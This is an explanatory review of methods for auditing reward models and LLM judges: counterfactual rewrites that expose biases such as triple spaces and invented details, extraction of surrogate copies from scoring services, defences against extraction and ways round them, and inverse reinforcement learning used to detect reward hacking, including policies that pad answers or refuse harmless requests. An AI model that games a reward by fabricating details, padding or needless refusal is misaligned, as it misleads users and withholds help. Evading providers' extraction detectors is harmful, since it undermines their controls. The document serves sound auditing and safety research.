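The search discovered the reward model's preference for triple spaces by accident, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The first candidate was minor spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. In the final test, the reward model scored the triple-spaced version at least a point higher on average, although the judge preferred the normally spaced version in 98% of pairs.

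In the uncited-quotation test, the prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a software update that secretly enabled a feature in a game. Most sampled answers contained no invented sources, and the rewriters added one, for example a statement from the game's publisher. Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader bias, so they wrote a new attribute by hand: specific invented details, false but not blatantly so. Answers with these details scored 2.52 points higher on average, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point gap means the reward model predicts a 93% chance that people will prefer the fabricated version.

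### The choice of prompts decides the finding

Before the search, Wang and colleagues checked their method on familiar formatting features. On 512 prompts drawn from a broad mixture of datasets, turning an answer into a list changed its score by 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide, the same change raised the score by 2.30. An auditor would therefore be right to report no preference for lists on the first set of prompts and a strong preference on the second.

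The effect of triple spacing varies even more. The spacing added 2.37 points when users sought support for a conspiracy theory and subtracted 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on 7 and too small to classify on the other 2. The average over all 20 is only about 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics could easily miss the bias.

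Auditors need to say which prompts their findings cover, whether or not they found a bias. The prompts should resemble those the policy will be given in training or use, though an outsider often has to guess what those are. Wang and colleagues used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting coherent, non-toxic topics from public chat logs, and they acknowledge that real users may ask different things.

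### Rewrites that change more than one thing

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others. Reber and colleagues showed this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they no longer did. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

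The team corrects for this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that starts with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The difference in score between the first and second rewrites is zero, because both have had their typos fixed. Across the whole experiment, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos there were, while the single rewrite gave an effect further from zero as the team added more. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

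The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Length may well violate the first assumption. A model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so those changes would not cancel.

On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect for length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, although Fein and colleagues still found length bias in 2026.

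To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the attribute instead of doing a double rewrite, although Reber and colleagues warn about this single-rewrite design. Wang and colleagues did tell the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and using three rewriters guards against the quirks of any one, though not against quirks that all three share.

Another problem is that many of the sampled answers to unethical requests were bare refusals, such as "I can't fulfill that request." The rewriters were supposed to keep the length about the same, but adding any attribute to a five-word refusal makes it much longer. Refusals that went on to describe how people get caught scored up to 1.87 points higher, but any extra sentence might have produced some of that gain. An auditor could check by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy of the refusal.

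Several signs point to bad rewrites:

- Different rewriters give very different effects, as with the long bullets.
- Rewriting an answer and then changing it back shifts the scores.
- The effect appears in one direction only. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test for this by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to grade how cleanly the pairs isolated the attribute, and it gave 78% to 86% of them the top mark, depending on the rewriter. But GPT-5 mini was one of the rewriters, so it might miss the kinds of changes it makes.

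### A judge that shares the bias

Defining bias as a disagreement between the reward model and the judge misses any bias they share. If both favour confident wrong answers, J(A) stays above 0.5 and the attribute never counts as a bias. The automated search drops such attributes early, because the judge's verdicts help decide which candidates survive each round, and no human sees the discarded ones.

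The risk is real because language models used as judges have their own biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists an answer's position, its verbosity and the model family that wrote it as documented influences, and warns that there may be undocumented ones. Wang and colleagues' judge, a Claude model, gave the highest win rate to Claude Haiku's rewrites for 11 of the 17 candidates. This may reflect a bias towards its own model family, or Haiku may simply have made more pleasing edits.

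Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable, and they print random pairs so that readers can see the flaws. This is convincing for triple spaces, but less so for attributes that people and judges find attractive, such as fluent overconfidence, because a judge is most likely to miss these.

A modest number of human labels can reveal the problem and partly correct it. Let q₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge agrees with people who prefer the version with the attribute, and q₀ the share in which it agrees with people who prefer the version without. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) turns the judge's win rate p into an estimate of the human one:

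θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, so the judge errs toward the attribute. A win rate of 0.48 then corrects to 0.30, so people reject the attribute in 70% of pairs, although the uncorrected figure suggests indifference.

High overall agreement between judge and humans is no substitute for this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding peaked when agreement was "almost perfect". Collecting thousands of verdicts narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value if the judge is biased. Arawjo's software instead estimates the judge's error from a human-labelled subset, and requires at least 15 labels.

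*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same judge error rates for two models can make a comparison favor the wrong one with high apparent confidence. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't assume that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers holds for answers rewritten to contain the suspected bias. People should label a random sample of the counterfactual pairs to estimate the judge's error rate on those pairs.

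### When the judge is the target

A language model used as a judge also needs auditing, and *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for its biases. The search starts with seven known biases and a dataset of better and worse responses. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse response to display one of the biases, and the judge chooses between the two responses and explains its choice. When the judge picks the worse response, the program asks it to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning. The teacher reads these explanations and names the tendencies behind them, such as overvaluing novel information or favouring answers that match the source text exactly.

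To validate a candidate, the teacher writes it into the wrong answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate is added to the list, and the search repeats for up to four rounds. The method relies on explanations, so it can't be applied as is to a reward model that returns only a number.

Lai and colleagues tested seven open models and validated between 14 and 48 biases in each. The biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than chance. Larger Qwen 2.5 models had fewer validated biases, with 48 at 1.5 billion parameters, 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion.

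These bias counts are probably too high. The validation rule accepts any increase in errors, so a candidate with no real effect could pass about half the time by luck, and there is no correction for multiple tests. The reported effects are also inflated because they were measured on the same JudgeBench pairs used to select the biases. The model with the most biases, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was already close to guessing, with an error rate of 48.6% on the unaltered answers.

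The rewriting may also have raised error rates partly by making responses longer. On another dataset, it raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and lengthened the rewritten responses from 183 tokens to 241 on average. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses back to the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%, which undid 18.5 points of the 21.5-point increase. They still conclude that length is not the key to the increase, since the rate stayed above where it started. The cut may also have removed the biased passages themselves, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase was due to length.

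Lai and colleagues have stronger evidence that the biases carry over to other judges. They wrote ten biases found in the 1.5-billion-parameter model into the JudgeBench answers and kept the pairs that Qwen3 32B misjudged whichever answer came first. After human review, 1,178 pairs remained. GPT-4o got 74.7% of them wrong, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 got 20.4% wrong. An auditor can therefore search for biases on a small, cheap model and test them on an expensive closed one. However, these pairs will overstate how often judges fail in general, because they were chosen for having misled one judge.

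### Biases that nobody proposed

A counterfactual test can only find biases that someone thought to test for, so Wang and colleagues planted some to see how often their search would miss them. They used a single reward model in both roles, adding a bonus for the planted attribute in one role and subtracting it in the other, with random noise on top. The attributes were an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They then checked whether the first step of the search, in which a language model proposes candidate attributes, would produce the planted one.

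It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that the language model was naming conspicuous differences between the answers whether or not they affected the score. How common the attribute was mattered more, and the success rate was highest when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many lacked it. Each estimate came from only ten runs.

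Wang and colleagues infer that they have probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for common, visible features of text, though any language model might guess the attributes they planted. The inference is weaker for rare features. None of the sampled answers on politics had triple spaces, and the search reached them only through a chance typo and several rounds of variation. In a comparison with about 320 candidates per method, five rounds of variation found more and stronger biases than proposing all the candidates at once, but Wang and colleagues ran each method only once.

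Auditors can also get ideas by searching labelled pairs statistically for surface features that predict the winner. *UNMASK* (2026) does this with the human preference labels in RewardBench 2 and recovers several known biases without any hint of what to look for. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by 161. These biases are in the benchmark's labels, so an auditor would still have to test each feature on the reward model. The search can also miss patterns that its candidate features don't capture. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived, which could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the candidates couldn't express it.

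When answers are very short, an auditor can test every one instead of guessing which to try. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

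The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One GRM model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and words for violence and abuse at the bottom. Another put "freedom" first and ranked mostly fragments of computer code lowest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In the second model, "homosexuals" came almost last, among the code fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the rejected responses of safety training data, but they could not confirm this from the scores. More frequent words also tended to score higher, regardless of how positive they were.

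They repeated the exercise with "the worst thing ever", and the reward models' rankings were not simply reversed. Scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the question was positive, and the pattern tended to reverse when it was negative. An auditor who asks only for the best answer will therefore learn less about how a model grades bad ones.

Chatbots rarely give one-word answers, so a low score for naming a group as the greatest thing ever doesn't show that the reward model penalises a paragraph about that group. To find out, the auditor would have to go back to counterfactual pairs and swap one group's name for another's in ordinary answers.

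In principle the method needs only query access with numerical scores, but in practice the auditor also needs the list of tokens and a service that accepts each one exactly, including word fragments and control tokens that a text interface may alter or block. If the service returned only rankings, sorting 128,000 tokens would take about two million comparisons. Testing every longer answer is impractical, because 128,000 tokens make more than 16 billion two-token combinations. Christian and colleagues instead used the reward models' gradients to guide the search for longer answers, which requires access to the weights.

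## Building a copy of the reward model from its answers

An auditor with only query access has no gradients to search with and may pay for every score. One way round this is to train a surrogate, a copy of the reward model built from its answers to queries. The auditor holds the copy's weights, so they can read its activations, use its gradients to find text that scores too high, and try out patches offline. (Inferring the reward from a chatbot's behaviour, without seeing any scores, is a separate problem.)

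Security researchers call this model extraction and mostly study it as a form of theft. For a reward model it would take four steps:

1. Choose the queries, which are prompts with one or more responses each.
2. Send them to the scoring service and record the scores or rankings.
3. Put a reward head on an open language model and train the whole thing to reproduce the scores. If the service returns only rankings, train it on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the original in the place of the human judge.
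4. Measure how often the copy and the original agree on queries kept out of training.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first three as the phases of an attack on a language model. The agreement in the fourth is usually called fidelity, as opposed to accuracy, which compares the copy with the right answers. An auditor needs fidelity because a copy more accurate than the original lacks some of the original's flaws.

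In the data-free variant, the copier has no realistic inputs, so a generator produces them. In much of the work on images, the generator is trained alongside the copy to find inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) points out that such a generator starts out producing noise and wastes thousands of queries before its images get informative answers from the original. A language model can write sensible text from the first query, and *LLM4MEA* (2025) uses one to generate browsing histories for copying recommender systems that return only ranked lists. Auditors of chat reward models need a generator less, since they can use public prompts and sample responses from open models.

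### The nearest precedents

No published study appears to have extracted a scalar reward model through a scoring service or used such a copy to audit the original. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which was designed to study how much preference data a reward model needs. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, sampled 600 responses to each and had a reward model with 70 billion parameters pick the better response in up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those choices, which amounts to copying the larger model from its rankings.

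They judged the small models by how highly the large one scored the responses that the small ones selected. In their idealised theory, scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over unselected responses is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and K is how far selection may move the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p at 1 and no limit from K, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations. A square-root-logarithm curve fitted the experimental results with R² between 97% and 99%. If the same curve holds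 for auditors, they can get a useful copy from fairly few comparisons but will need many more to make it much better.

*Order-Disorder* (2022) comes closer to an audit, though it attacks a search engine's text ranker. The attacker trains a copy on triples drawn from the ranker's result lists, uses the copy to find a phrase that raises the rank of an irrelevant passage, and inserts the phrase into a passage that the real ranker scores. An auditor looking for reward hacks would do much the same. Most other evidence comes from classifiers, so the claims below about reward models are inferred from them.

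### When only the head is unknown

The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose the developer left a public language model unchanged and trained only the reward head, as with the GRM model built on a frozen Llama 3. The auditor can run the public model and compute the hidden state h for any response. If h has 4,096 dimensions, the head has 4,096 weights and one constant, and each score gives one equation in these 4,097 unknowns:

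r_i = w · h_i + b

So 4,097 scores determine the head exactly if the equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Thesia and Suthar credit Tramèr and colleagues with first recovering simple linear models from a public service in this way. If the service rounds its scores, solving the equations can magnify the rounding errors, so the auditor would do better to collect several times as many scores and find the best fit.

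Most developers also fine-tune the layers below the head, so the head no longer receives the h that the auditor computes from the public model. The real h depends non-linearly on billions of altered parameters, and no number of queries is sure to recover them, because different settings can produce the same scores. The auditor can easily miss this mismatch in h, because 4,097 independent equations in 4,097 unknowns always have a solution. The solved head will reproduce every score used to find it but get new ones wrong. To detect this, the auditor can leave a few hundred scores out of the equations and test the solved head on them. If it predicts them up to rounding, the auditor very probably has the right h. Otherwise, the auditor has to train a full copy and settle for similar behaviour.

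Rankings carry much less information than scores. Even when h is known, learning that A ranks above B gives only an inequality:

w · (h_A − h_B) > 0

If w satisfies every such inequality, so does 2w, so the auditor can learn the direction of w but not its length. A score between −10 and 10 with four decimal places can take about 200,000 values, so it carries up to 17.6 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. If every comparison halved the remaining possibilities, finding the direction to about one part in 100 along each dimension would take roughly 27,000 comparisons. With randomly chosen pairs, it would take many more.

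### Copying text classifiers with nonsense

The best-known result for text is from *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, in which Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google. They assumed the copier also starts from BERT but has none of the training data. Some of their queries were random words, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the sentiment classifier rated 76.5% likely to be negative. Others used text from Wikipedia.

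Purely random queries were not enough for tasks that depend on how two texts relate. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the team made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. When the task was to answer questions about a passage, they made each question from words in the passage, with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end. A reward model also scores a response in relation to a prompt, so an auditor would probably need similar methods or real text.

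| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
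| Yes-or-no questions, 50 times the data | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not tested | 72.7% |

The copies of the sentiment classifier are nearly as good as the original, but the cheap copy for yes-or-no questions is poor, since always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. Extra queries soon stopped helping. With Wikipedia text, the sentiment copy reached 89.6% with a tenth of the queries in the table and was still at 91.4% with ten times as many.

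Most of the copy's ability came from pretraining. When Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network on Wikipedia queries without pretraining, it reached at most 58.9 F1. Starting from XLNet instead of BERT, a weaker model, raised the score from 86.1 to 89.2, even though the original was a BERT model. For accuracy, this suggests that an auditor should start from the best open model available. To reproduce a reward model's flaws, its own base model may be a better choice, since some reward model biases come from pretraining.

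When the classifier returned only its chosen label, without probabilities, the copies' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the test measured only whether the labels were right, and a chatbot's training also depends on the gaps between scores, so an auditor may still need the scores.

### Fewer queries, mostly for images

Much of the recent progress on query efficiency concerns images. Thesia and Suthar replaced the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, and searched for images on which the original model's predictions were most uncertain. With 2,000 queries, their copy agreed with a classifier of house-number digits 52.1% of the time, over 16% better than earlier generators. This agreement is far above chance for ten digits but far too low for an audit.

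Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, also used Stable Diffusion and needed about a hundredth as many queries as earlier data-free attacks. They found that testing a copy on artificial images can overstate how well it matches its target. One copy, trained on 45,000 artificial images, agreed with its target on 97.5% of other artificial images but only 74.0% of real ones, because the artificial images were too easy. An auditor could overrate a copy of a reward model in the same way by having a language model write all the queries and then testing the copy on more text from the same model.

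*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction methods for copying chatbots, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. A bigger budget didn't reliably produce a better copy. With two methods, the copies became less capable as the budget grew. With two others, the copies stayed as capable but became less like the original at 10,000 queries. All these copies learned from written replies, so the result may not apply to copies that learn from numerical scores.

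### Agreement on ordinary and on rare inputs

High overall agreement between a copy and the original model can hide the disagreements that an auditor cares about most. Oliynyk and colleagues separated the images that the original classified correctly from those it got wrong. They favored the copier by providing the original training images, the same architecture and 45,000 queries.

| Original classifier | Overall agreement | Agreement where the original is right | Agreement where the original is wrong |
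|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

A copy with 93.5% agreement may still fail to reproduce most of the reward model's mistakes, which are what an auditor is looking for. The copy can match correct answers just by learning the task, but the mistakes are specific to the reward model.

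A copy may be more likely to reproduce a consistent bias than a rare flaw. If a reward model adds points for length everywhere, almost every query carries evidence of the bias, and the copy should learn it. The copy won't learn a preference for triple spaces unless some queries contain them. If a flaw affects one response in 10,000, a training set of 100,000 scores contains about ten examples, and a copy that ignores the flaw can still match the reward model on the other 99.99% of responses. Auditors should therefore include counterfactual pairs for suspected flaws in the training queries and separately report how often the copy agrees with the reward model on such pairs.

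Text models also become less predictable on strange inputs. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The five gave similar answers to ordinary test questions (90.4 F1 between pairs of models) but not to random-word questions (41.2). The copies also matched the original less closely on random-word questions. Even the copy trained on such questions agreed with the original at only 50.5 F1 on new ones, compared with 78.1 on ordinary questions.

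### Measuring how close the copy is

Ranking agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of response pairs that the copy and the original put in the same order. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the original scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and the copy scores them 0, 0.1 and 2, ranking agreement is perfect, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89.

Correlation can also mislead if the auditor pools responses to different prompts. Suppose the original scores two responses to an easy prompt 10 and 11, and two responses to a hard prompt 0 and 1. The copy scores the first pair 11 and 10, and the second pair 1 and 0. The copy ranks both pairs backwards, yet the correlation over all four responses is 0.98, because both models score the easy prompt's responses higher. If the auditor first subtracts each model's average score for each prompt, the correlation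 is −1.

The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), builds in this kind of correction. It was designed for agents that act step by step, and first puts each reward function into a standard form, C(R), that removes differences which can't affect the best policy. It then uses the Pearson correlation ρ:

D = √((1 − ρ(C(R₁), C(R₂))) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1, the maximum, for exact opposites. For single responses to a prompt, the natural standard form is the score minus the prompt's average. The distance is then 0.24 in the three-response example and 1 for the backwards copy. The 2020 paper proves that the distance limits how much worse a policy optimised for one reward can do on the other.

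EPIC ignores scale, which matters in training, so the auditor should also compare the spread of the scores. *STARC* (2023), a later framework for comparing rewards, makes explicit that the result also depends on which inputs the auditor samples. Suppose the original model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the model wrongly adds 5 points to one response in 10,000. A copy that lacks this flaw but otherwise matches the original has an EPIC distance of only about 0.01 from it. Yet with β at 1, those 5 points multiply the odds of the response by about 148.

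### Confirming a flaw on the original

A gradient search looks for the text that the copy overrates most. It finds flaws the copy has inherited from the original, but also the copy's own mistakes, and a harder search is likely to find more of the latter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the same design as Aouad and colleagues, in which a "gold" reward model labels data for smaller ones. As a policy optimised a small model's score, that score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. Aouad and colleagues add that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

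So every flaw found in the copy is a hypothesis about the original. The auditor should write fresh counterfactual pairs for it and test them on the scoring service, as for any other candidate. If the original doesn't show the flaw, its scores on those pairs can be used to correct the copy. Some methods for copying image classifiers work similarly, querying the original with inputs designed to fool the copy and then training the copy on the answers. Finding no flaws in the copy is weak evidence that the original has none, since the copy may have failed to learn them.

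A patch developed on the copy needs the same check. A length penalty changes only the score, so the auditor can apply it to the original's scores and measure the result. An edit to the copy's hidden states can't be transferred to the original, because the two models' internal layers may represent text differently.

### Defences that also affect auditors

A provider can't easily distinguish an auditor from someone stealing the model, so defences against extraction can distort an audit. Krishna and colleagues tested two such defences. The first used a classifier to detect nonsensical queries, with 99% accuracy on random words, and gave them random answers. The second, watermarking, deliberately gave wrong answers to 0.1% of queries so that a stolen copy would memorise those answers and reveal its origin. An auditor could mistake either the random answers or the planted errors for real flaws.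 Krishna and colleagues concluded that determined copiers could get round both defences.

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the scores a service returns to suspicious accounts. They tested this defence mostly on image classifiers (25 of 34 combinations of model and dataset), but also on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Without noise, three smaller models copying a 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points from 12,042 queries. With enough noise to cut the larger model's own accuracy by a quarter, the two stronger copies gained nothing.

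A copier can repeat each query and average out the noise. In the image test, recovering an essentially clean copy took about 16 repeats per query. A provider can block this by always adding the same noise to the same input, which forces the copier to find or write near-duplicates. *Caliber* proves how many repeats it takes to average out the noise in one input's scores, but the minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model is still unknown.

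Noise affects the direct tests in the previous section less, because they already average over many pairs. In the earlier example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score raises the number of pairs needed from about 200 to about 300.

Other defences monitor the pattern of queries. Thesia and Suthar's detector looks for series of queries that drift steadily in one direction, as happens when each query depends on the previous result. In the chatbot benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, two detectors detected a method that generates queries from templates and follow-up questions, but could barely tell normal traffic apart from queries drawn from a fixed pool. An auditor who sends thousands of near-identical counterfactual pairs may well trigger such a detector.

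### Terms of service and trade secrets

Extraction may also break the provider's rules. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, in violation of the company's terms of service. It said one of them, DeepSeek, had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some of which used Claude as a reward model by asking it to grade answers against rubrics. An auditor matching Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset would need 300,000 comparisons, and that traffic might look much like DeepSeek's to the provider.

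Whatever the auditor's purpose, a good copy would give its holder much of what the developer keeps secret by withholding the weights. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models and warn that their benchmark doesn't authorise anyone to copy a model against its licence or terms of service. Legal protection for researchers is patchy, so an auditor would be wise to get written permission before starting. The auditor could keep the copy private and publish only the counterfactual pairs confirmed on the original model, so that others could check the findings.

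## Inferring the reward from the chatbot it trained

Outsiders who have only the chatbot get no scores to analyse or to train a surrogate on, but they can infer something about what the reward favoured from which answers training made more common or rarer. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and roboticists used it long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

### The reward implied by two sets of probabilities

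The earlier formula for the ideal policy also works in reverse. Written with its normalising factor Z(x), which makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, the formula is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term, called the implicit reward, is the penalty strength times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied the response's probability. The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt.

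Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises one response's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers another's from 0.1 to 0.05. The first has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, and the second −0.069. The constant cancels, so their rewards differ by 0.139. An auditor who wrongly assumed that β was 1 would calculate a difference of 1.39. But a third response that stayed at 0.1 would fall halfway between the other two whatever β was, so an auditor who doesn't know β can still compare the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

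*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the implicit rewards. If a chatbot was trained only with DPO, the implicit reward is the only reward to audit.

The calculation requires the probability of the whole response under both models. Anyone with both sets of weights can get it by multiplying the token probabilities, but chat services usually return only text. An auditor can estimate the probability of a one-word answer by asking the same question many times. If the true probability is 0.2, 1,000 samples would usually give an estimate within about 0.025 of it. Sampling doesn't work for longer answers. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability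 of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the auditor would almost certainly never see it twice.

Even for an auditor with the weights, log ratios can exaggerate changes in rare responses. If a response's probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, its log ratio is −6.9, ten times the size of the log ratio for a doubling, though users would almost never see that response. To correct for this, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* multiplies each log ratio by the response's average probability under the two models. The researchers tested this weighted score on a Gemma model they had fine-tuned to favour ten words related to authority, and it recovered those words better than any other measure they tried.

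The weighting can discard real information held in improbable responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model's implicit reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. The implicit reward ranked a correct cycle above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never generated a correct cycle. An auditor who looked only at likely responses would miss that the model had learned to recognise correct cycles.

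Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than reward models with a linear head do. When both were trained on the same data, the implicit reward models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. So if an auditor rewords an answer and its implicit reward drops, the developer's reward model may still give both wordings similar scores.

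The formula also returns a reward for any two models, even when no reward model caused the difference between them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* applied it to Gemma and Llama, which come from different companies. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama ranks "Freedom" first as the greatest thing ever and "Love" almost last. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward from a model trained only to copy example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

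### Working from samples alone

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid the need for probabilities. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, requires only samples from the chatbot before and after RLHF:

1. For each prompt, sample one response from the trained chatbot and four from the earlier model.
2. Have a new network score all five.
3. Train the network to pick out the trained chatbot's response.

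If R₀ is the score of the trained chatbot's response and R₁ to R₄ are the other scores, the loss is

L = −log( e^R₀ / (e^R₀ + e^R₁ + e^R₂ + e^R₃ + e^R₄) )

With R₀ at 2 and the others at 0, the network gives the right response a probability of 65%, and the loss is 0.43.

The network only compares five explanations of the same set, one for each response that might have come from the trained chatbot. Under each explanation, the probability of the set is the product of all five responses' probabilities under the earlier model, times e^R for the response attributed to the trained chatbot, divided by the unknown Z(x). The product and Z(x) are the same in all five cases, so they cancel. Up to the usual constant for each prompt, a perfectly trained network would learn the log ratio, which is the reward divided by β, so the reward's scale stays unknown here too.

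Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with five reward models they had access to, so they could compare each reconstruction with the original.

| Reward model used in training | Rank correlation with reconstruction | Pairs ordered the same way | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
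| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives a correlation of 0.89 as the minimum across all configurations, but in its results 0.89 is the maximum. Even the best reconstruction reverses about one pair in eight, and it took 50,000 contrastive pairs. With 5,000 the correlation was 0.79, and using 100,000 didn't raise it above 0.89.

The last column shows the results of a second check. A reward can correlate well with the original and still train a different chatbot, so Beigi and colleagues trained the earlier model again on the reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare the result with the original chatbot. The retrained chatbots' win rates were close to 50%, the rate expected if GPT-4 couldn't tell which was better.

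The match was less close on other measures. In a comparison of methods, the average score under the true reward model was 2.15 for the untrained model, 4.41 for the retrained one and 4.55 for the original chatbot, so retraining recovered 94% of the gain. But the KL divergence from the original chatbot fell only by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. DPO, run on the same kind of samples with the trained chatbot's responses marked as preferred, got closer on both measures without building a separate reward. Reproducing a chatbot's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its reward model has been found. The retraining also reused the original training settings, which an outsider wouldn't know.

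Beigi and colleagues say openly that they don't need the exact reward used in training, only one that explains the change in behaviour. They use it to look for reward hacking, in three settings:

- a policy that had over-optimised an imperfect stand-in for a known "gold" reward
- a policy that padded its answers
- a policy that refused harmless requests

They split the reconstructed reward into sparse features, identified the features that contributed unusually strongly to the reward on known hacked responses, and used them to detect other hacked responses. AUROC was 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 in the three settings, compared with 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the reward the policy had been trained on. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it suits an auditor who already suspects a hack.

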